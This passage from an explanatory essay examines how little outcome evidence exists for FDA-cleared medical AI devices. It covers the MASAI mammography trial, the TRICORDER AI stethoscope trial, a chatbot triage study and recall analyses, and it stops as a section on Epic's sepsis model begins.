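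Windecker and colleagues asked whether the devices had been tested in any clinical study. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) asked how many makers had gone on to collect outcome-based evidence. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they could link 34 to a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of studies. Twelve of these trials had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Three trials had a patient-centred outcome as their primary endpoint, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and the other three measured things such as workflow. Twenty-five of the 34 enrolled no more than about 500 people. Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices but only three of the trials.

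This census almost certainly missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly by following links on the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. A company supplies that information when it applies for clearance, so a trial that a university began two years later would probably not appear. The researchers also searched the medical literature for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission", but this would miss a paper that did not name the product. Many trials of AI tools exist. A review cited in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* counted 86 randomised ones by the end of 2023, although not all of them concern products cleared in the United States.

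Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of the undercount. Windecker and colleagues found prospective studies, randomised or not, for 53 devices on a list two-thirds as long as the one Abulibdeh and colleagues used. Abulibdeh and colleagues found 34 trials of any design. They describe all 34 as prospective but class four as retrospective in their breakdown. Some companies evidently ran prospective studies that they did not register, or did not link to their FDA summaries.

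The figure of three depends on each trial's primary endpoint, so it would exclude a trial that measured accuracy first and deaths second. It is also based on what investigators set out to measure, so it could include a trial that measured survival and found no improvement. The figure of 1,357 is too high as a count of products. Using the same list a month later, Rowe and colleagues found 1,357 listings but only 1,063 distinct product groups.

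Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of every ten trials with a patient-centred primary endpoint, the true number would be 30, still under 3% of the distinct products. Their census is therefore good evidence that outcome trials of cleared AI are rare. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledged, is that they did not examine any devices without AI, so the census cannot show that AI gets easier treatment than other devices. Most devices without AI also reach the market by the 510(k) route, and their record may be no better.

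Abulibdeh and colleagues described IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, as a product that spread abroad after FDA clearance, but this appears to be a mistake. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a long investigation by the news site STAT, mentions no clearance. It quotes a South Korean investor and researcher, Yoon Sup Choi, as saying that neither US nor Korean regulators required a clinical trial before IBM sold the program. That doesn't prove Watson was never cleared, because the 510(k) route does not require a trial either. But Watson was clinical decision support software, and the FDA had not yet issued guidance on software of that type, according to Mondaq's *What's the deal with Watson*. The FDA's later guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, places some of these programs outside the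 legal definition of a device. Unless someone produces a record of clearance, Watson is not evidence of what kinds of products the FDA clears.

Watson illustrates the problem with reference labels. Most studies of the program measured how often its advice matched that of local oncologists. At a hospital in Copenhagen, the two agreed in about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. Elsewhere, agreement reached 96% for some cancers. Doctors at a single New York hospital had trained Watson, so these figures mainly measured how closely other hospitals' practices resembled that hospital's, and did not show whose patients lived longer.

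### Why an accurate tool may not help patients

The patients in a test often differ from those in a clinic. A company assembling stored X-rays may leave out blurred images, or patients whose diagnosis was never certain. It may also take its cancer cases from a specialist centre, where tumours are larger and easier to see. The software could find 90% of those tumours but a much smaller share of the small, faint ones that emergency doctors miss.

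Software can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. Suppose the sickest patients at the training hospitals had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. These images look slightly different, so the software could score well by recognising the machine. It would keep scoring well on any test set from hospitals with the same practice, then fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. External validation catches a shortcut only if the new hospitals differ in a way that makes it fail, and the engineers may not know what that difference is.

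Even if sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same, the flags become less trustworthy as the disease becomes rarer. The table shows what the imaginary software would do to 10,000 patients in three settings:

| Share of patients with cancer | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a test set with many added cancers | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 100, as in the original example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
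| 1 in 1,000, as in a younger population | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Radiologists in a reader study with many added cancers learn that flags are usually right. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a doctor in an emergency department will react to a flag after seeing hundreds of them and learning that most are wrong.

Those reactions can eliminate the benefit even though the software's sensitivity stays at 90%. In the original example, doctors would find 75 of the 90 flagged cancers unaided, and they follow up ten of the other 15. If they also find six of the ten cancers that the software misses, the software raises their total from 81 to 91. But if they rely on the flags and look less carefully at everything else, they may find only two of those ten, for a total of 87. If they also tire of false alarms and follow up only three of the 15, the total falls to 80, one fewer than without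 the software.

The benefit of software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue also depends on how long the queue is. A program that recognises every blocked artery saves no time if a radiologist is free to read the scan immediately. Petrick and colleagues describe a model, built by FDA scientists, that estimates the time saved from the number of radiologists, their reading speed and how often patients arrive. In a busy hospital the program may save a stroke patient valuable minutes, but the patients it moves down the queue wait longer, and an accuracy test measures neither effect.

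### Whether every tool needs an outcome trial

A defender of the FDA's approach could fairly reply that many of the listed tools don't diagnose anything. Alshahrani found that 399 of the 1,614 listings were for imaging machines such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners, where the AI typically sharpens the picture or helps to position the patient. Another 466 fell under two codes for image-processing software. *AI in imaging* explains that this software outlines organs, enhances images or displays them in a more useful way. Together these two groups make up just over half the list. Few people would require mortality data before a hospital could buy a scanner that produces less grainy images.

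Some measurements carry more risk, however. Some programs measure plaque in the coronary arteries, and doctors may one day use the result to choose a treatment. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* warns that clearance does not establish that two current products would give comparable measurements. If the measurements differ, a patient's treatment could depend on which program the hospital bought.

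Programs that only sort images have a built-in safeguard, because a clinician still has to read every scan. The approved uses of stroke-alert software, for example, describe it as "not intended to be used as a primary diagnostic device". If the software misses a stroke, the patient gets the same care as they would have without it, provided the clinician reads the scan as carefully as before. But the software can help patients only by changing what clinicians do, and those changes can also cause harm.

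A stronger objection is that outcome trials can require too many patients, as the X-ray example shows. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 patients would die of lung cancer during the trial without the software, and the software prevents three of those deaths. Researchers would need about 2.25 million patients, or roughly 56,000 at each of the forty hospitals, to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference with the usual 2.5% risk of favouring useless software by luck. They would need even more because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another. Nobody could run a trial of that size for each of the hundreds of products that reach the market every year.

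The right outcome to measure depends on what the maker promises, and it isn't always deaths. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, describes software that helped pathologists find small tumour deposits in lymph nodes. With it, the laboratories ordered fewer expensive extra stains and missed no cancer that had spread. A hospital that buys such a tool to save money needs to know that patients do no worse, but it doesn't need proof that they live longer.

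Medical AI needs trials because most of it offers only a small improvement on what doctors already do, and people most easily fool themselves about small improvements. Some developers have argued that the benefit is too obvious to need a trial. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, defended Watson by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes, but almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, so that effect is visible without a comparison group. Choi suggested that IBM had a commercial reason to avoid trials. Hospitals were already buying Watson, so a trial could bring in little new business, and a disappointing result would do great damage. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar point about start-ups, whose investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit.

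*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls for evidence proportionate to the risks of what the software does and where people use it, which seems right. By that standard, three out of 1,357 exaggerates the problem, because many of the other devices never needed an outcome trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort all the devices by how independently they act or how closely doctors supervise them, so we cannot tell from their census how many useful trials are missing. We can make a rough estimate from the work of Rowe and colleagues, who classed 380 of the listings as tools whose main output is an alert, a risk score or a prediction, and 104 as tools for planning or guiding treatment. If only those 484 needed an outcome trial, and all three trials were of tools in that group, the share with a trial would still be below 1%.

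## Evidence from randomised trials of AI in medical care

Outcome trials of cleared AI devices are rare in the United States, but researchers worldwide have run dozens of randomised trials of medical AI. A few are large enough to show what a regulator could learn by requiring such a trial.

### What researchers assign by chance

In a trial of the imaginary X-ray software, researchers could randomise individual patients, so that the computer displays its flags for some and hides them for others. But the same doctors would treat both groups. If a doctor learns from the flags where small tumours are often missed, she may find more of them in the patients without flags too, and the trial will underestimate the software's effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising doctors, or prevent most of it by randomising whole hospitals, as in the forty-hospital trial.

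Randomising hospitals rather than individual patients makes a trial less precise, because patients at the same hospital tend to be alike. To compensate, statisticians multiply the number of patients they would otherwise need by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients at each site and ρ measures how alike they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.01, the multiplier is 1.59 with 60 patients per site and about 11 with 1,000.

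Whatever the researchers assign, they normally use an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group that chance put them in, even if nobody used the tool on them. Otherwise, doctors would in effect choose the patients for the AI group, and those patients might be sicker or healthier than the rest. The result therefore reflects the tool, the people who used or ignored it, and the routines they worked in. The same software could help patients at one hospital and do nothing at another where nobody opens the screen that shows its flags.

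Researchers can run such a trial without understanding how the software works. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, used a similar point to defend opaque AI against critics who argued that doctors should not rely on a system whose reasoning no one can explain. London replied that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, he thought that checking a result could matter more than being able to explain it. A rule that favoured explainable systems over more accurate ones might harm patients.

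But London's drug examples support a stricter standard than accuracy. Doctors trusted aspirin because patients' pain eased, which is evidence about outcomes, while much of his article concerns whether a system's predictions are correct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that an accurate prediction does not show that acting on it will improve anything.

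They also argue that evidence supports using a system only for the kinds of people, circumstances and workflows that the evidence covers. Their example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. Good test results justify using it to detect the disease, but a clinic that wants it to decide who sees a specialist needs further evidence from that setting. London would probably accept most of this, since he too wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which it had been validated.

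Opacity makes it harder for a regulator to judge how far a trial's result extends, even though the result itself is just as sound. If a drug leaves the body through the kidneys, doctors can predict problems in patients with kidney disease before anyone runs a trial in them. It is much harder to predict which new scanner or group of patients will make an opaque program fail.

### MASAI, a trial in breast screening

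In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether software could take over some of the work. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on the image.

Researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022, and followed them for two years. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and they include the ones that screening missed. In January 2026 Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

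| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a set margin worse than the old one. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of the two radiologists. It passed narrowly, with an observed ratio of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. If the two groups had had equal rates, an interval of the same relative width would have reached about 1.34, and the trial would have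 failed to show non-inferiority.

Non-inferiority was a reasonable test because the software's main attraction was saving radiologists' time, and women are no worse off if their screening takes less labour but is equally good. The size of the margin, however, is a value judgement about how much extra risk the saved labour justifies. A 20% increase in interval cancers would mean about one extra case for every 2,800 women.

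The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Doctors diagnosed 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the university's announcement of "Fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the women in the trial. But chance could easily produce a gap of 11, and the confidence interval includes ratios above 1.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity as measured here can rise even if the extra cancers found are harmless. Nobody can count cancers that have not yet shown up, so sensitivity here means the cancers that screening found as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. That is 76 more cancers found, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have appeared at a later screening, in which case earlier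 treatment could help. Some might have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Even if all 76 had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the calculated sensitivity would have risen to 78%.

There is some reason for optimism, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity did not rise for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and which doctors most often suspect of being harmless. But the trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer, so its endpoint, though unusually good, is still a surrogate.

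MASAI's setting also limits what other countries can conclude from it. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so most American clinics have no second reading to eliminate. They could still use the software to mark suspicious areas, but MASAI did not test that use separately.

### Why superiority would take over a million women

Suppose the true rates are exactly those that MASAI observed, and researchers want to show that AI-supported screening is better, not merely no worse. The standard formula for the number of women in each group is:

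n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.00155 and 0.00176. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The numerator is about 0.026, and the denominator is 0.00021 squared, or 0.0000000441. The trial would therefore need about 590,000 women in each group, or nearly 1.2 million altogether, eleven times as many as MASAI enrolled.

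The trial needs so many women because the difference it has to detect is tiny, and the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference. If AI prevented half as many interval cancers, the trial would need about four times as many women. A trial that measured deaths from breast cancer would have to run for much longer as well.

Outcome trials can be far smaller where bad outcomes are common. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews randomised trials in heart and blood-vessel disease. In one Taiwanese trial, software helped doctors interpret hospital patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). With 15,965 patients, researchers detected a 17% lower rate of death within 90 days. The confidence interval ran from a 30% to a 1% reduction, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the trial shows that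 researchers can measure deaths with an ordinary number of patients if they choose seriously ill patients.

### The stethoscope that most practices stopped using

MASAI's software processed mammograms that radiologists were going to read anyway, but in the TRICORDER trial of an AI stethoscope, British doctors chose when to use the tool. The stethoscope, made by the US company Eko Health, records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals. Software reports whether the patient may have a weakened heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or a damaged valve. In an earlier accuracy study, it detected weakened hearts with 91% sensitivity and 80% specificity, according to Imperial College London's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*.

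There was good reason to hope it would help. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) noted that 70% to 80% of heart failure diagnoses come only after an emergency hospital admission, although most of these patients had already seen a general practitioner. Earlier diagnosis would let patients start cheap, effective treatment sooner.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 205 general practices with 1,553,175 registered patients. Ninety-six practices received stethoscopes and training, and 109 continued as usual. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records was 0.94 times as high in the practices with the stethoscope as in the others, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02. Giving practices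 the device therefore produced no detectable benefit, and an increase in diagnoses of more than about 2% would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, so it reached fewer than 2% of patients at the practices that had it. By the end of the year, 70% of those practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker said some practices used it less over time because it added steps to routine care and did not connect well with their electronic records.

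The trial's protocol called for intervention, such as repeat training, if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. They averaged about 11, but this was still too few to change the diagnosis rate of a whole practice.

Five months before the full results appeared, news stories had given a very different impression. *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* (Galvin, 2025) reported that doctors were more than twice as likely to diagnose heart failure in patients they examined with the device. That comparison came from a conference presentation given after the trial had finished. The statistician Thomas Lumley explained the discrepancy in *Waiting for the details* (StatsChat, 2026). The researchers had compared patients examined with the stethoscope with similar-looking patients at the other practices, and found 2.33 times as many heart failure diagnoses. They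 could link only about half of the examined patients to their records. The trial had randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine with the stethoscope, so this comparison was not randomised. Florian Klinglmueller, a reader of Lumley's article, pointed out that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease.

The two results are hard to reconcile if the device really multiplied diagnoses by 2.33. The examined patients made up at most 1.8% of all patients, but they had symptoms such as breathlessness or swollen legs, so their risk of heart failure was probably well above average. If their risk had been only average, the practices' total diagnoses would have risen by about 2%, which the trial could easily have missed. If it was five times the average, the total should have risen by about 12%, which is far outside the confidence interval.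 At least part of the 2.33-fold difference therefore probably reflects which patients the doctors chose to examine.

Blood tests or scans showed that two-thirds of the patients the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. That may be acceptable for a cheap first check, but it adds work for doctors who are short of time.

Patients get no benefit from a device that doctors don't use, so a health service deciding whether to buy thousands of devices needs TRICORDER's result for whole practices. A company could fairly object that the trial tested the health service's ability to adopt a device, and that a regulator should care only whether the device works when doctors use it. The objection has some force, because better record systems could increase use without any change to the algorithm.

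The benefit of medical AI may also depend on where it is used. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a Nigerian trial in which an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease compared with routine obstetric care. Where heart scans are scarce, a quick test has more room to improve on what doctors already do.

### Chatbots that did better without their users

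The user of a medical chatbot may be a patient with no medical training. In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose a response, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

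The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming conditions.

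In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users often failed to include it in their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and people were not good at identifying them. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, one chatbot reply correctly advised emergency care and the other suggested lying down in a dark room.

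Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the chatbots on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

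This randomised trial tested how well people and chatbots performed together. It did not produce outcome-based evidence, because the participants were not ill and the researchers scored their answers to invented cases. It did reveal a problem that had not shown up in tests of the chatbots alone. The University of Oxford (2026) concluded that such systems need real-world testing before deployment, as new medicines do. Bean and colleagues proposed a more gradual approach, in which a chatbot would first have to succeed with volunteers and invented cases, then move on to increasingly realistic conditions. A regulator could require the first stage without much delay or expense, since the researchers collected all their data in under two months and paid each participant £2.25.

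The results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, many people were using much more capable systems. Bean and colleagues acknowledged that a newer model might ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly, or might do better only on exams.

Newer studies have not settled which is right. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 and two other models on a fixed set of questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. The fixed questions could not test what happens when a frightened person forgets to mention a symptom.

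*SymptomAI* (2026) assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States to one of five AI interviews about their symptoms. The researchers expected at least one system instructed to ask follow-up questions to produce more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than a conversation led by the user. This is a good way to find out how a chatbot should interview people, but all five groups used AI, so the trial could not show whether people do better with a chatbot than without one.

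### What the successful trials measured

Most published trials of medical AI report success. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Ong and colleagues found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint in 22 (71%) of their 31 cardiovascular trials. These results do not mean that AI improved patients' health in about three-quarters of the trials.

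Most of the successes in the cardiovascular review were on intermediate measures, such as how quickly staff completed a scan or how often doctors made a diagnosis. AI saved time in all six trials that measured how long a procedure took. Only three of the 31 trials had a primary endpoint that the reviewers considered a hard clinical outcome (death, new strokes and other vascular events, or the return of an irregular heart rhythm). All three favoured AI. The trial of vascular events involved 21,603 stroke patients in China, and those whose doctors had AI support had a 26% lower rate of new events over three months.

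The evidence from randomised trials is better than a sceptic might expect, but there is still very little of it. Ong and colleagues combined three trials of software that analyses medical images and found that 3.2% of patients in the AI groups had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 4.3% in the other groups. Leaving out any one of the trials made the difference statistically insignificant, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

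Intermediate measures, or surrogate endpoints, can mislead. In an Italian trial that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, software increased the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. Removing adenomas can prevent cancer, but most never become cancerous, and the extra ones that software finds may be the least dangerous. The increase is promising, but a regulator cannot work out from it how many cancers the software prevents.

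In other trials, staff often did not act on what the software found. A Danish system that analysed emergency calls detected 85% of cardiac arrests, but dispatchers frequently disregarded its alerts and did not recognise significantly more arrests with its help. An American program alerted doctors to diagnoses missing from patients' records. The trial identified 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses with the alerts as in the control group, which could have been reported as a great success on its own. But doctors accepted only 22.1% of the alerts, and later measures of the quality of care did not significantly improve.

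The quality of the trials is also a problem. Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 to be at low risk of bias, meaning their design left little room for a misleading result. Ceccarelli and colleagues gave that rating to 16 of 54. Drug trials can use a dummy pill to hide who is getting the treatment, but it is hard to hide from doctors whether a computer is advising them. Doctors who know they are testing a promising tool may examine patients more carefully or interpret a doubtful result in its favour. Deaths are much less open to this influence than judgements about whether a scan went well.

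Publication bias could also inflate the success rate, because researchers and companies have less reason to publish a disappointing trial and journals may be less interested in it. Suppose, for example, that researchers run 100 trials, half on useful tools and half on useless ones. If each trial has an 80% chance of a positive result when the tool is useful and a 2.5% chance when it is useless, about 41 will be positive. If the researchers publish all of those but only a quarter of the rest, 74% of the published trials will be positive, the same share that Ceccarelli and colleagues found. The example doesn't prove that publication bias explains their figure. Ong and colleagues did not assess publication bias, because they had too few comparable trials for the usual statistical methods to be reliable.

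If researchers publicly register a trial and its primary endpoint before they start, others can see when no result appears or when a different endpoint is reported instead. For example, the stethoscope trial's published protocol named the rate of heart failure diagnoses across whole practices as a primary endpoint, so readers could tell that the conference result was not the main one. Twenty-seven of the 31 cardiovascular trials gave a registration number, although one of these had registered late.

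Large patient totals can also be misleading. The cardiovascular trials involved 1,685,717 patients, but 92% of them were in the stethoscope trial, and most of those were never examined with the stethoscope. Ceccarelli and colleagues found no two trials that tested the same system in the same clinical context. In drug regulation, a second trial guards against a chance result in the first, but most of these AI tools have not yet had a second trial.

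### Versions and reporting rules

By the time a trial's results are published, hospitals may be using a newer version of the software. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. If the new version scores at least as well on stored mammograms and radiologists use it in the same way, much of the trial's result reasonably applies to it. The case for applying the result is weaker if the developer changes the cut-off for sending a scan to two radiologists, because the cut-off was part of what the trial tested.

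A regulator cannot make this judgement unless the researchers report exactly what they tested. CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds 14 items on AI to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to state the type of AI, its version and its intended use. They have to explain how they obtained and selected the input data, which patients and data they excluded, and how they handled poor-quality inputs such as blurred scans. They also have to describe how the system fitted into the trial site, what skills its users needed, what it produced and how that output affected decisions. They have to report any analysis of the system's errors, or explain why they did none, and say whether others can access the system or its code.

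These rules cover only how researchers report a trial, so a trial could comply with every item and still have a poor comparator or a trivial endpoint. But the items include the details that determine where a result applies. For example, if a report does not say that the researchers discarded one scan in ten as unreadable, a hospital with older scanners may expect much better results than it will get.

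Ong and colleagues found that the typical cardiovascular trial reported 57% of the 14 items, and none reported them all. The most common omissions included the rules for excluding input data, an analysis of the system's errors and the version of the algorithm. Without the version, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one that did well in the trial.

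## Evidence from AI devices already in use

A regulator can test its evidence standards by checking whether devices it allowed onto the market with weak evidence cause more problems than other devices. If they do, the regulator probably should have required more evidence. This check depends on post-market surveillance, the collection of reports and data on a product after its release. Two research teams have tried it on the FDA's list of AI devices, but all the available records lack a lot of information.

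### Recalls, incident reports and safety notices

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a faulty product. For software, this often means issuing a patch and warning customers. Most recalls are voluntary, and a company that fixes a fault in a routine update may never label the update a recall.

The FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE, holds reports of injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers have to report certain incidents, while doctors and nurses can choose to. Somebody first has to suspect the device, which is difficult when the software's error is failing to flag something. If the imaginary X-ray software misses a tumour and another doctor finds it a year later, probably nobody will suspect the software. Until 2019, an FDA programme also let manufacturers file many reports as summaries that the public could not see, as Coleman and Pencina (2025) note in *Targeted Postmarket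 Surveillance*.

In Europe, manufacturers must issue field safety notices to tell users about corrective action, and national regulators post them online. The notices cover anything from a labelling error to a malfunctioning algorithm. But a notice appears only after the manufacturer decides to act, and only for products sold in Europe.

Safety records for AI devices overlap little. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices in the United States, and 22 of those appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European notices. The search relied on the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may have missed some entries. In August 2026 ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, asked hospitals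 to send it reports of errors involving AI because it saw a gap in the data.

### Do devices with less evidence have more recalls?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function.

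Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many of the AI devices had not been on sale long enough to have later recalls. Lee and colleagues also estimated recall-free survival, which allows for devices with a short history. Recalls still seem to come early by that measure, with 3.4% of devices having a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

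The researchers then checked the FDA's public summaries for reported validation studies. After adjusting for specialty, clearance date and type of company, they found that devices without a reported study had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). When recalls are rare, the ratio of odds is close to the ratio of risks. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of devices from private ones. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units.

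Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may press public companies to launch too soon. Higher sales could explain the pattern just as well, because a fault has far more chances to appear in a product that 2,000 hospitals use than in one that two use. The recall database does not record how many patients each device has examined, so analysts cannot use it to calculate a rate comparable to a driverless car's crashes per mile.

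Ren and colleagues used the classification that Windecker and colleagues had made of the same 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Share with a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

In the raw figures, devices without a reported study appear about three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Most of this difference disappeared after adjustment, which left an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high for devices without a reported study. The 95% interval for this hazard ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are consistent with a slightly lower rate as well as a much higher one. For a typical device, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a reported study and 4.9% without one, and both estimates were very uncertain.

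Ren and colleagues still counted missing information as evidence of higher risk because they used an unusually lenient rule. Their Bayesian model combined the data with prior assumptions to produce 5,000 plausible values for each hazard ratio, and they accepted an association if at least 80% of those values fell on the same side of 1. A 95% interval excludes 1 only if at least 97.5% of the values fall on the same side. The 80% rule therefore allows up to a one-in-five chance that the association runs the other way. The rule is sensible for choosing what to investigate next, but the model considered more than 30 characteristics, so a few associations could easily have passed by luck, even though the model pulled weak ones towards 1.

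Hardware probably accounts for much of the raw difference. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the standalone programs. A company may recall a scanner because of an electrical fault unrelated to its AI.

Differences in hardware could make devices with clinical studies look less prone to recall even if the studies had no effect. In an invented example, 200 scanners have a recall rate of 12% and 600 programs have a rate of 2%, with or without studies. If makers reported studies for 50 of the scanners and 500 of the programs, the devices without studies would be 150 scanners with 18 recalls and 100 programs with two, a rate of 8%. The devices with studies would have 16 recalls among 550, a rate of 2.9%. Both rates are close to the real ones.

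Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, but they had no data on sales or on how hard each company looks for faults. A careful company may recall more products than a careless one because it finds more problems. The model also adjusted for problems discovered after release, such as people using a device in ways its maker did not expect. If poor testing causes such problems and they lead to recalls, this adjustment would make the effect of poor testing look smaller than it is.

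The two studies covered largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they modestly support the idea that devices with limited evidence are more likely to be recalled.

Recalls give much less support to the idea that limited evidence predicts harm to patients. A company may recall a product because of a misprinted label that harmed no one, and it has no reason to recall software that works as designed but doesn't help anyone. Recalls can therefore reveal some cases where an approver wrongly released a harmful product, but they rarely reveal the release of a useless one.

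### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the software calculated a risk score from the patient's record, and it could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

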